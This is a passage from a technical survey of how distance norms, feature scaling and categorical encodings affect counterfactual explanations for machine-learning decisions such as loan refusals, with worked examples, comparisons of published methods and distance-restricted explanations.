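The scaled ℓ2 formula in the paper divides each squared change by the standard deviation, which does not remove the units. Multiplying all LSAT scores by ten would multiply the squared change by 100 but the standard deviation by only ten, so LSAT changes would be penalized ten times as heavily. Dividing by the square of the standard deviation would remove the units, and judging by the published numbers, the researchers may have done this. If the network is roughly linear, the printed formula makes each change proportional to the feature's weight times its standard deviation. Person 2's LSAT score changed about 75 times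 as much as the GPA, although the unscaled answers imply that a point of GPA affects the prediction more than twice as much as a point of LSAT. Under the printed formula, the standard deviation of LSAT would therefore have to be more than 100 times that of GPA, even allowing for rounding, but among these five people it is about 22 times.

Between the last two columns, the norm changes from ℓ2 to ℓ1 and the scaling changes from the standard deviation to the MAD, so the experiment alone cannot show which change kept GPA fixed. The behaviour of ℓ1 at a straight boundary suggests that the norm explains why only one score changed, and the scaling explains why that score was the LSAT. Unscaled ℓ1 would probably have changed GPA, which has the larger effect per point. A run with MAD-weighted ℓ2 or unscaled ℓ1 would have separated the two effects.

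### Categories

MAD-weighted ℓ1 does not work for race as it stands, because it divides by the MAD, and a feature with only the values 0 and 1 has a MAD of zero unless the two are equally common. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) replaces the MAD of such features with the standard deviation times a constant that makes the two comparable. The paper writes the constant as Φ⁻¹(3/4) ≈ 1.48, but Φ⁻¹(3/4), the value that three quarters of a standard normal distribution lie below, is about 0.674, and 1.48 is its reciprocal. For normally distributed data the MAD is 0.674 times the standard deviation, so 0.674 is the right constant. Using 1.48 would make the distance for a change of category about 2.2 times smaller than intended.

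A feature with more than two categories needs an encoding. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. If the categories of housing are renting, owning and living with family, a tenant has (1, 0, 0) and an owner (0, 1, 0). Going from renting to owning changes the encoding by (−1, 1, 0), which has ℓ0 = 2, ℓ1 = 2, ℓ2 = √2 and ℓ∞ = 1. A single change of category therefore counts as two under ℓ0 and ℓ1. If income is scaled by its range, this change is twice as large under ℓ1 as going from the lowest income in the data to the highest. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 avoids the double counting but arbitrarily makes living with family twice as far from renting as owning is.

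A better solution is to treat the columns as a group and count 1 if the category has changed and 0 if it has not. *GeCo* (Schleich, Geng and colleagues, 2021) measures categories this way and divides numerical changes by the range. A program that has to keep the separate columns can get the same result by halving their changes under ℓ1 or dividing them by √2 under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ a changed category already counts as 1, but that is also the largest possible range-scaled numerical change. Once one category has changed, every other feature can change by any amount within its range without increasing the distance.

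One-hot columns also allow impossible inputs, such as a person who both rents and owns. Russell calls these "nonsense states" and excludes them by requiring every column to be 0 or 1 and the columns of each group to add up to 1. DiCE adds the second requirement to the function it minimises, but on its own this would still allow a person to be encoded as half renter and half owner. Schleich and colleagues let the user group columns and consider only combinations of values that occur in the data.

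Some features are part number and part category. Russell gives the example of a credit dataset that records the number of months since a borrower's last missed payment, but uses −7, −8 and −9 as codes with special meanings, such as the absence of any credit record. Under every norm, a change from −7 to −8 is the same size as a change from 7 months to 8, even though the first is a change of category. Russell's encoding keeps one column for the number of months and adds a column for each code.

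### Gower and Mahalanobis distances

Gower distance combines numbers and categories in one formula. Each feature i contributes a difference u_i between 0 and 1, which is the change divided by the range for a number, and 0 or 1 for a category. The distance is the weighted average

(w₁u₁ + … + w_m u_m) / (w₁ + … + w_m),

where the weights w_i are now the importance given to each feature. With equal weights this is range-scaled ℓ1 divided by the number of features. Suppose income changes by 15 on a range of 100, debts change by 3 on a range of 50, and housing changes category. The Gower distance is (0.15 + 0.06 + 1)/3, or about 0.40, and housing makes up more than four fifths of it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which tests whether language models can find minimal counterfactuals to their own decisions, uses Gower distance as its main measure. It converts ordered categories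 to ranks and treats the ranks as numbers.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for how features vary together. Its formula is √(δᵀS⁻¹δ), where S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of features varies jointly. If the features are uncorrelated, it equals ℓ2 after dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.05, raising only one gives 1.67, and raising one while lowering the other gives 3.16. Ordinary ℓ2 gives 1.41, 1 and 1.41 for the same changes.

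Mahalanobis distance is thus smaller for changes that follow the pattern of the data, such as an increase in both education and income. Minimizing it can make changes less sparse, since changing one feature alone can give a larger distance than changing two. The distance also requires S to have an inverse, which it lacks if the data include a full set of one-hot columns, because those columns always add up to 1.

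### Defaults in 2025 and 2026

Recent toolkits and benchmarks do not share a default distance. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists ℓp distances, especially ℓ2, among the common choices and warns that the choice significantly affects results. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that evaluations typically fall back on Manhattan, Euclidean or Gower distance because a meaningful distance for a specific problem is hard to define.

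In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same preprocessing, because earlier studies had prepared their data differently and the apparent differences between methods may have come from the set-up. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) tested the method they present in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* on 140 datasets. The table compares their choices with those of DiCE and Tabei.

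| Work | Numbers | Categories | Measure of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | min-max scaling, then division by the MAD | one-hot columns | weighted distance |
| Furman and colleagues | min-max scaling | Hamming distance | ℓ2 for numbers, combined with Hamming in proportion to the number of features of each kind |
| Tabei | division by the MAD | share of categories changed | root mean square for numbers, averaged with the share for categories |
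| Bobek and colleagues | scaling to between 0 and 1 | one-hot columns in blocks | weighted cosine distance |

The cosine distance in the last row depends only on the angle between two inputs. Doubling both features, from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6), gives a cosine distance of zero, so a small value does not guarantee a small change. Other evaluations leave out categories. The ℓ2 measure in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) covers only continuous features, so changing someone's occupation would add nothing to the distance. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses ℓ1 for proximity and reports the number of changed features separately.

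These defaults can change which of two counterfactuals is nearer. Suppose one counterfactual for a person in the Adult data changes age by 20 years and another changes only marital status. Under MAD-weighted ℓ1, with a MAD of about ten years, the age difference is 2 and the marital status difference, counted once, is 1. Dividing by the range of 73 years instead reduces the age difference to about 0.27, so the counterfactual that changes age becomes the nearer one.

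## Choosing between few changes, a small total and a small largest change

Once the features are on comparable scales, a norm combines the changes to them into one number. For a decision about a person, that number usually represents effort. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) present MACE, a program that finds nearer counterfactuals than several earlier methods. They conclude that people would need significantly less effort to get the decision they want. That conclusion follows only if distance measures effort, and each norm implies a different theory of what makes a change hard.

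### Four theories of effort

ℓ0 counts each changed feature once, however far it moves. This suits changes that take the same effort whatever their size, such as obtaining a certificate or correcting an entry in a credit file. Correcting the entry for a £30,000 income takes no more work if it was recorded as £3,000 than if it was recorded as £29,000. Counting features also makes sense when the aim is to understand a decision rather than act on it. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, trace the usual preference for sparse explanations to psychological research in which people could process only five to nine pieces of information at once. They also give the main objection, that ℓ0 counts a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise the same.

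Under the ℓ1 norm, each extra unit of a change adds the same amount to the total. This works best when all the changes draw on one budget of money or time. If an applicant can save £250 a month, paying off £6,000 takes twice as long as paying off £3,000, and money spent on the debt cannot also go into savings. The weakness of a constant rate is that it treats the twentieth hour of weekly overtime as no harder than the first.

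Minimising ℓ2 gives the same answer as minimising the sum of squared changes, because taking a square root does not alter the order. Doubling a change therefore quadruples what it adds to the sum. This suits features that get harder to change the further they have moved, and it favours working slightly longer hours and paying off a little debt over doing a lot of either. But squaring also makes small changes count for very little. Changing ten features by 0.01 of their range each gives the same ℓ2 distance as changing one feature by about 0.03, and many people would rather make the one change than the ten.

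ℓ∞ counts only the largest change, which is right when the changes run in parallel and the question is how soon the applicant can reapply. In the original loan example, the applicant could get the loan by paying off £3,000 and staying another year in the job. At £250 a month, the debt takes twelve months to pay off, and the applicant completes the extra year in the job over the same period, so the wait is one year rather than two. If each change is measured by the number of months it takes, ℓ∞ is the waiting time. This no longer holds once the changes compete for the same money or attention.

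No norm rules out impossible changes, such as getting younger. Those need separate constraints, which Karimi and colleagues and most later toolkits let the user specify.

### One refusal, three ways out

Suppose a lender's classifier uses income, debts, savings and years in the present job, each divided by its range, and a search for ways to reverse a refusal finds three counterfactuals:

- A raises income by 0.6.
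- B lowers debts, raises savings and lengthens the time in the job, by 0.25 each.
- C lowers debts and raises savings, by 0.28 each.

| Counterfactual | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1** | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | **0.25** |
| C | 2 | **0.56** | **0.396** | 0.28 |

A is nearest under ℓ0, C under ℓ1 and ℓ2, and B under ℓ∞. Some of these results are sensitive to small changes in the data. If the range of incomes in the data were 10 per cent wider, A would be a change of about 0.545, which would make it nearer than C under ℓ1 but still much farther than C under ℓ2.

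The options in the table also differ in what the applicant would have to do. A might require a new career. B avoids any drastic change but requires three separate projects, and it beats C under ℓ∞ only because its largest change is 0.03 smaller. Few applicants would take on a third project for that difference, unless the features measured waiting time.

### Mixing the norms

A designer who finds each theory of effort partly right can combine them. Karimi and colleagues define a distance of the form α·ℓ0 + β·ℓ1 + γ·ℓ∞, in which none of the weights is negative. They want the result to lie between 0 and 1, but the condition they print, (α + β)/J + γ = 1 for J features, does not ensure this. With four features and all the weight on the count, α would be 4, and changing every feature would give a distance of 16. The version that Schleich and colleagues use in their program GeCo does stay between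 0 and 1:

α·ℓ0/J + β·ℓ1/J + γ·ℓ∞, with α + β + γ = 1.

For the three counterfactuals, with J = 4, it gives these distances:

| α (count) | β (total) | γ (largest) | A | B | C | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.188 | 0.140 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.244 | 0.176 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.469 | 0.320 | A |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.396 | 0.307 | C |
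| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.219 | 0.210 | C |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.510 | 0.238 | 0.252 | B |

Moving a tenth of the weight from the total to the count is enough to replace C with A. When γ is zero, α/β is the amount of total change that counts the same as changing one more feature. A involves 0.04 more total change than C but changes one feature fewer, so it is preferred once α/β exceeds 0.04. One way to set the weights is therefore to ask how much extra total change an applicant would accept to leave one more feature alone. If the answer is a tenth of a feature's range, α should be a tenth of β.

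Equal weights on the number of changes and their total size favour changing a single feature. With α = β and γ = 0, changing one feature gives a distance of at most 1 + 1 = 2, leaving out the common factor, while changing two gives more than 2. Any one-feature counterfactual therefore ranks ahead of all those that change more features, even if it moves its feature across the entire range. This partly explains the results Schleich and colleagues got when they varied the weights in tests on Adult and on a dataset of credit card customers. GeCo always changed a single feature, both with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and with weights of about a third each. They warn that this change may be larger than a combination of changes to several features, and advise including ℓ0 only if the aim is to limit the number of features changed.

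Adding ℓ∞ had no significant effect in their experiments, and they suggest this is because ℓ1 already limits the largest change. A simpler reason applies when every answer changes only one feature. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are then equal, so shifting weight between them cannot change the order of the answers.

Including the number of changed features (ℓ0) in the distance can also compensate for an imperfect search. Schleich and colleagues built artificial classifiers that grant a request only if every feature on a list passes its threshold. For people who failed every condition, the ℓ1-nearest counterfactual changes exactly the listed features, since any further change would add distance. But with ℓ1 alone, their search algorithm, GeCo, changed an average of 1.7, 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4 features when one, two, three and four were required. With half the weight on ℓ0, it changed only the required ones.

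MACE made a similar unnecessary change in their comparison. For one person in the Adult dataset, GeCo raised capital gains from 0 to 4,787, while MACE raised them to 4,826 and also raised capital losses from 0 to 20. Both programs were minimising ℓ1, but the researchers let MACE stop within 0.001 of the minimum, so its answer could include a small useless change. A user who saw only MACE's answer might conclude that capital losses mattered.

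### Why age kept appearing

Under ℓ∞, even a perfect search can return useless changes. Karimi and colleagues' experiment on the Adult data shows why this matters. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a person has a high income. They found the nearest counterfactual for each of 500 people with a negative prediction. Many of these counterfactuals changed the person's age, and a substantial share made the person younger. For the people affected, the researchers searched again with age fixed and measured how much further away the nearest counterfactual was.

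| | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose nearest counterfactual changed age | 13.2% | 20.4% | 84.4% |
| Average increase in their distance with age fixed | 9.0% | 100.3% | 32.8% |

Karimi and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the forest's predictions are strongly correlated with age, which would raise a question of fairness. The increases in distance support that interpretation, but the figure of 84.4 per cent is much weaker evidence than it looks. Under ℓ∞, a feature can change by up to the size of the largest change without adding to the distance. We therefore can't tell from age's presence alone whether changing it was essential, helped a little or simply didn't add to the distance.

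The three-feature classifier from earlier, with weights of 4, −1 and −1, shows how the two rows of the table can move in opposite directions. The ℓ1 answer changes only x₁, and ruling that out quadruples the distance, from 0.5 to 2. The ℓ∞ answer changes all three features. Ruling out a change to x₂ raises the distance by only 20 per cent, from 1/3 to 2/5, because slightly larger changes to the other two features can make up for it. So a feature appears in fewer answers under ℓ1, but tends to be harder to replace when it does appear. The Adult results fit this pattern. Age appeared about a quarter as often under ℓ1 as under ℓ∞, and holding it fixed doubled the distance on average.

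Under ℓ0, age was often one of several equally good options. Of the 66 people whose counterfactual changed age, 8 could get the other prediction by changing only their occupation and 19 by changing only their capital gains, with no increase in distance. The choice between tied answers depends on the solver, so another solver might have given a figure other than 13.2 per cent.

The three increases are averages over different groups of 66, 102 and 422 people, so they do not compare the norms on the same cases. The share of answers that change age also depends on which alternatives the program considers. A baseline that picked the nearest real person in the data who received the other prediction changed age for 78.8 per cent of people under ℓ0, 92.0 per cent under ℓ1 and 95.6 per cent under ℓ∞, probably because two real people who are otherwise similar are seldom the same age.

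*ReasonX* offers more direct evidence of this free movement, because the tool can return a region of equally near counterfactuals instead of a single point. In tests on five datasets about income and credit, with 100 people in each test, minimising ℓ1 always led to a single point. Minimising ℓ∞ could lead to regions of two to nine dimensions, depending on the dataset and set-up, so *ReasonX* could vary up to nine features without making the counterfactual more distant.

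A small weight on ℓ1 removes most of this freedom. In the example with A, B and C, B remains the nearest as long as ℓ∞ has more than about 61 per cent of the weight and ℓ1 has the rest. A weight of 0.05 on ℓ1 therefore keeps the preference for a small largest change, while making every unnecessary change increase the distance.

### A penalty, a dial and a switch

*Explanations Based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanation Method, which combines ℓ1 with the square of ℓ2. The method searches for a small addition δ to an input, such as extra strokes on a handwritten digit, that would change the class. It minimises a sum that includes the penalty β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², which statisticians call an elastic net, and a term that favours realistic inputs.

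For the three-feature classifier, the elastic net penalty gives the ℓ2 answer, (−0.444, 0.111, 0.111), when β = 0. It gives (−0.461, 0.078, 0.078) when β = 0.1, and the ℓ1 answer, (−0.5, 0, 0), when β is 1/3 or more. The elastic net can therefore leave features exactly unchanged, unlike a p-norm with p between 1 and 2.

The elastic net also removes the instability of ℓ1 when two weights are nearly equal. In the earlier near-tie between x₁ and x₂, it changes both by about 0.25, whichever has the slightly larger weight. The explanation then includes two features where one would have been enough, but this may be acceptable if people may compare explanations from before and after the lender retrains its classifier.

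*DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change p and get new counterfactuals immediately, without retraining. A value of 0.01, for example, favours counterfactuals that change few features. During training, the program repeatedly picks an input, a target class and a value of p, and finds the examples of that class nearest to the input under the corresponding distance. A generative model learns to produce similar examples, with p as one of its inputs.

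Such a small p works because raising any positive number to the power 0.01 gives something close to 1, so the sum of the changes raised to that power is close to the number of features changed. The sums are 0.995 for A, 2.959 for B and 1.975 for C. As p increases, A is nearest until p reaches about 0.91, then C until about 3.58, and then B. Increasing p therefore gradually shifts the preference from few changes to a small largest change, although for p below 1 the formula violates the triangle inequality and is not a norm.

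A low p does not guarantee few changes. At p = 0.01, a change of a thousandth of a feature's range still counts as 0.93, so a tiny change is penalized almost as much as a large one. The model generates new values, and the paper acknowledges that a low p encourages it to concentrate the changes on some features but does not keep the rest fixed. An applicant may still receive a list with several tiny adjustments. The choice of p mostly affects numerical features, because a one-hot column changes by 0 or 1, and both stay the same when raised to any positive power.

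*ReasonX* offers a choice of ℓ1 or ℓ∞, with no setting in between. It reports the nearest counterfactual in each region that a decision tree assigns to the other class, not just the nearest overall. In one demonstration it returned two, at distances of 0.185 and 0.894. A person can therefore reject the nearest counterfactual and consider the next one. A badly chosen norm also does less harm when it only ranks a list than when it selects a single answer.

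In some tools the choice makes little difference. Brughmans and colleagues compared versions of their program that aim for few changes or for a short distance on 40 datasets, and found that the two often gave the same explanation. Their program starts from a real example with the other class and copies its values into the instance one feature at a time. The example fixes the size of each change, so the versions can differ only in which features they copy. The choice of norm can matter much more in a method that can also adjust the size of each change.

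### What every norm leaves unsaid

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, classify explainers by the formal properties their answers satisfy. From nine such properties they derive five types of counterfactual. They prove that explainers which minimise a distance, a count or a set of features all produce the same type, "credulous sufficient reasons". An answer of this type lists new values that are guaranteed to change the class only if everything else about the instance stays the same.

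These explainers differ only in how they rank candidates such as A, B and C. A program that looks for minimal sets returns both {income} and {debts, savings} if neither debts nor savings alone can change the class. It rejects B's set because that set contains {debts, savings}. Looking for minimal sets avoids weighing one feature against another, but it leaves the applicant with more than one answer.

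Changing the norm can therefore change the advice without making it more dependable. In the original loan example, both routes to a grant work whatever the values of the other features. Other counterfactuals depend on features they do not mention, and no norm distinguishes these from the dependable ones. An applicant who pays off a debt over two years will probably see other features change in the meantime.

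Amgoud and Cooper think that another type would often serve people better. It names current values that could not be replaced by any others without changing the decision. One of their examples is a classifier that suggests the beach only on hot days. "If it had not been hot" covers every other temperature in one phrase, whereas the usual kind of counterfactual has to list mild and freezing weather separately. They base this view on research showing that people prefer short explanations, not on a test of the five types.

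Explanations of this type will often not exist for decisions such as loans. A refused applicant whose income changes from £30,000 to £20,000 is still refused, so not every other income would have changed the decision. The same is true of every set of features in the loan example, because the applicant's position could always get worse. Amgoud and Cooper also consider explanations that name features without giving new values useless to a person, but a short list of features can help someone who suspects an error in the file by showing them which entries to check.

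### Evidence from users

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested the theory of effort directly in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*. They asked 362 participants about suggested changes at various distances from their current situation. Acceptance of a suggestion did not correlate with its distance. Willingness to act was highest for the closest suggestions and roughly constant for the rest. This gives some support to looking for the nearest counterfactual, but very little to treating a distance of 0.4 as better than one of 0.5. Stated willingness is also an imperfect guide to what people would do over the months that such changes usually take.

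Closeness may matter more for learning how a system behaves. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had novices play a game in which they chose plants to feed to aliens and received counterfactual feedback on their choices. Some players saw the closest counterfactual, and others saw one chosen to resemble the data. Those who saw the closest one benefited more, although the two groups reported no difference in their experience. The study compared closeness with realism, so its results do not favour one norm over another.

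The kind of feature also affects understanding. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 participants to predict the decisions of a simple AI system after seeing explanations. The participants understood explanations about categorical features more readily than explanations about continuous ones. Range-scaled ℓ1 counts a change of category as much as the largest possible change in a number, so a program that minimises it will tend to avoid changing categorical features, even though these participants found them easier to understand.

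None of the three studies gave people the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ explanations of the same decision and compared the results. Until someone runs that experiment, which would be easy, the choice has to rest mainly on arguments about effort. Brughmans and colleagues note that user preferences vary with the context and that some people prefer more complex explanations.

In American consumer lending, Regulation B requires creditors to give specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Its official commentary sets no fixed limit, but says that disclosing more than four reasons is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". A program could follow this by allowing at most four features to change and minimising ℓ1 among the counterfactuals that remain. This limits how many changes the reader has to consider, without treating a huge change to one feature as better than modest changes to two. In the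 example with A, B and C, this method still selects C with a cap of four, and would select A only with a cap of one.

A sparse counterfactual is not a substitute for the reasons for a refusal, however. Under the commentary, a creditor using a credit scoring system also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If raising income alone would have reversed the decision, the nearest counterfactual under ℓ0 might mention only income, even if high debts had lowered the score just as much. A lender that wants to offer advice as well as meet its legal duty would need to list the suggested changes and the principal reasons separately.

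## Fixing a radius and reading the feature sets it returns

A norm ranks changes by size, and a radius sets the largest change to consider. When contrastive explanations must stay within a radius, changing either the norm or the radius can change the list of explanations.

### Definitions with a radius

Huang and Marques-Silva added a radius to the definitions of both kinds of explanation, and Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, developed the theory further. As before, v is the instance's input, c its class and κ the classifier. A set of features X guarantees the class within radius ε if

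∀x. [ (⋀_{i∈X} x_i = v_i) ∧ ‖x − v‖_p ≤ ε ] → κ(x) = c.

A set of features X guarantees the class within radius ε if the class never changes when those features keep their present values and the others vary within that radius. X is a distance-restricted abductive explanation if it guarantees the class and no smaller subset of X does.

A set Y can change the class within radius ε if

∃x. [ (⋀_{i∉Y} x_i = v_i) ∧ ‖x − v‖_p ≤ ε ] ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

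A feature set Y is a distance-restricted contrastive explanation if some input within distance ε of the instance has a different class and differs from the instance only on features in Y, and no proper subset of Y has this property.

Both papers call a set "weak" if it meets one of these conditions but may contain superfluous features. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, instead call any set that guarantees the class within the radius a "sufficient explanation". They look for one with the fewest features, which is stricter than requiring that no feature be superfluous.

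If a set of features can change the class, it still can after more features are added, because the added features can keep their original values. Adding features also preserves a guarantee of the class, because fewer features are then free to vary. So to check that either kind of set is minimal, it is enough to try leaving out each feature on its own. A set X guarantees the class exactly when the features outside X cannot change the class.

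### What an adversarial example contains

The features that change in an adversarial example always include a contrastive explanation for the same norm and radius. To prove this, let x be an adversarial example within ε of v, and let D be the set of features on which x differs from v. Since x has a different class from v, changing only features in D can change the class within ε. If this is still possible without one of the features in D, we remove that feature, and we repeat until every remaining feature is necessary. This process ends because D is finite, and the remaining set is a contrastive explanation. It cannot be empty, because with every feature fixed the only possible input is v, which has class c.

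The contrastive explanation inside D may need different feature values from those in the adversarial example. Take the earlier three-feature classifier, which returns class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the instance (1, 1, 1), which has class 1. Under ℓ∞ with a radius of 0.6, (0.6, 1.5, 1) is an adversarial example that changes features 1 and 2. The contrastive explanation is {1}, because lowering x₁ to 0.45 is within the radius and changes the class even with x₂ at 1. Leaving x₁ at 0.6 and returning x₂ to 1 restores class 1, so testing only the adversarial example's values could wrongly suggest that both features are necessary.

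Conversely, if a set Y can change the class within ε, there is an adversarial example within ε that changes only features in Y. Izza and colleagues make the stronger claim that if an input x is within the radius and the features on which it differs from v can change the class, then some adversarial example is at least as close to v as x is. This is not always true. Under ℓ1 with a radius of 1, the input (0.9, 1, 1) differs from v only on feature 1, which can change the class. But this input is only 0.1 from v, and the nearest adversarial examples are more than 0.5 away. The weaker statement is enough for everything that follows.

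### Each kind of explanation determines the other

Without a radius, each abductive explanation is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Such a set is called a minimal hitting set. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the same relationship holds for any norm and radius, provided both kinds of explanation use the same ones.

The proof works because the two conditions are opposites. X guarantees the class exactly when the features outside X cannot change it. Those features can change it exactly when they include a whole contrastive explanation. X therefore guarantees the class exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and the minimal such sets are the abductive explanations. Similarly, Y can change the class exactly when the features outside Y do not guarantee it, which is the case when Y contains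 at least one feature from every abductive explanation.

For example, if the contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, holding feature 1 fixed blocks both, and so does holding features 2 and 3 fixed. The abductive explanations are therefore {1} and {2, 3}.

If the radius contains no adversarial example, there is no contrastive explanation, and the only abductive explanation is the empty set, since the predicted class cannot change within the radius even when no features are fixed. Izza and Marques-Silva write ∅ for both results in one of their examples, but a program should display them differently. The empty set is a valid abductive explanation, whereas ∅ in the contrastive case means that no explanation exists at this radius.

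### Recovering the unrestricted definitions

If the ℓ0 radius is set to m, the number of features, every input satisfies ‖x − v‖₀ ≤ m, because no input can differ from the instance on more than m features. The definitions then become the original ones, which have no distance restriction.

With a smaller ℓ0 radius of k, the contrastive explanations are exactly the unrestricted ones that have at most k features. An adversarial example within the radius changes at most k features, so no minimal set has more than k. If a set has at most k features, the radius doesn't limit how much their values can change. In the loan example, a radius of 1 gives {income}, and a radius of 2 adds {debts, years in job}.

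The other norms limit how far features can move, so a radius of m has no special meaning for them. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that a large enough radius still covers all inputs if every feature has a minimum and maximum value. When they replaced a small radius with the full range of the data in tests on heart disease, the average explanation grew from 29 to 61 per cent of the features. If a feature has no limits, no finite radius under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ covers every input.

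### The three-feature classifier at every radius

When only the features in Y can change, the earlier formula for the distance to a straight boundary, |g| / ‖w‖_q, still applies if we set all the other weights to zero. In the example, the score is 2 and the weights are 4, −1 and −1, so the distance for {1, 2} under ℓ2 is 2/√(16 + 1), or about 0.485. The table gives the distance for every set. The boundary belongs to class 1, so the radius has to exceed the distance in the table.

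| Features free to change | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {2} or {3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.4 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.333 |

These numbers are the thresholds of the sets. As before, the limits on x₁ make no difference.

A set is a contrastive explanation when the radius is above its threshold but not above the threshold of any smaller set inside it. Under ℓ∞, for example, {1, 2} is a contrastive explanation for radii above 0.4 and up to 0.5, after which {1} is enough. The next table lists the contrastive explanations this rule gives and the abductive explanations found by duality.

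| Norm | Radius ε | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | below 1 | none | ∅ |
| ℓ0 | 1 or more | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| ℓ1 | up to 0.5 | none | ∅ |
| ℓ1 | above 0.5, up to 2 | {1} | {1} |
| ℓ1 | above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| ℓ2 | up to 0.471 | none | ∅ |
| ℓ2 | above 0.471, up to 0.485 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| ℓ2 | above 0.485, up to 0.5 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
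| ℓ2 | above 0.5, up to 1.414 | {1} | {1} |
| ℓ2 | above 1.414, up to 2 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| ℓ2 | above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| ℓ∞ | up to 0.333 | none | ∅ |
| ℓ∞ | above 0.333, up to 0.4 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| ℓ∞ | above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| ℓ∞ | above 0.5, up to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| ℓ∞ | above 1, up to 2 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
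| ℓ∞ | above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

At a radius of 0.48, ℓ1 returns no feature sets, ℓ2 returns {1, 2, 3}, and ℓ∞ returns {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Someone who saw only the ℓ1 result would conclude that the decision was robust. The ℓ2 result suggests that all three features have to change together, but under ℓ∞ changing two is enough, as in the input (0.52, 1.48, 1). Holding feature 2 fixed guarantees class 1 under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

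At a radius of 1, ℓ0 returns {1}, {2} and {3}, while the other three norms return only {1}. Under ℓ0, x₂ can rise from 1 to above 3 because that still counts as one change.

The sets do not show how much each feature matters. Under ℓ2, feature 2 belongs to the only contrastive explanation at a radius of 0.48 and to none at 0.6, although its weight is the same. At the smaller radius the classifier only just changes its answer, so even a small contribution from feature 2 is necessary. At the larger radius, changing feature 1 alone is enough to change the answer.

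Under ℓ1, every contrastive explanation in the table has a single feature. This always happens when the instance's class occupies a convex region and the feature values are unbounded, because the earlier argument about the corners of the ℓ1 ball also works when only some features can change. If changing a set of features can change the class within the radius, changing at least one of them alone can too.

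### Equal radii are not a fair comparison

At the same radius, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. The ℓ1 search at radius 0.48 therefore returned nothing partly because it covered a smaller region. Any feature set that can change the class within ε under ℓ1 can also do so under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so the same bias would affect a comparison of the norms at a fixed radius on any classifier.

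A fairer comparison sets each norm's radius to a multiple of its minimum distance to a change of class, which is 0.5 for ℓ1, 0.471 for ℓ2 and 0.333 for ℓ∞. The next table uses several multiples.

| Radius ÷ norm's minimum distance | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | {1} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 1.05 | {1} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 1.25 | {1} | {1} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| 2 | {1} | {1} | {1} |
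| 3.5 | {1} | {1}, {2, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| 5 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1}, {2, 3} |

At a radius just above the minimum, ℓ1 returns {1}, while ℓ2 and ℓ∞ return {1, 2, 3}. These are the features that change in each norm's nearest counterfactual.

The difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ appears as the radius grows. Feature 1 becomes sufficient on its own at about 1.06 times the minimum under ℓ2, but only at 1.5 times under ℓ∞. At twice the minimum, all three norms give the same result, so testing only this multiple would show no effect of the norm.

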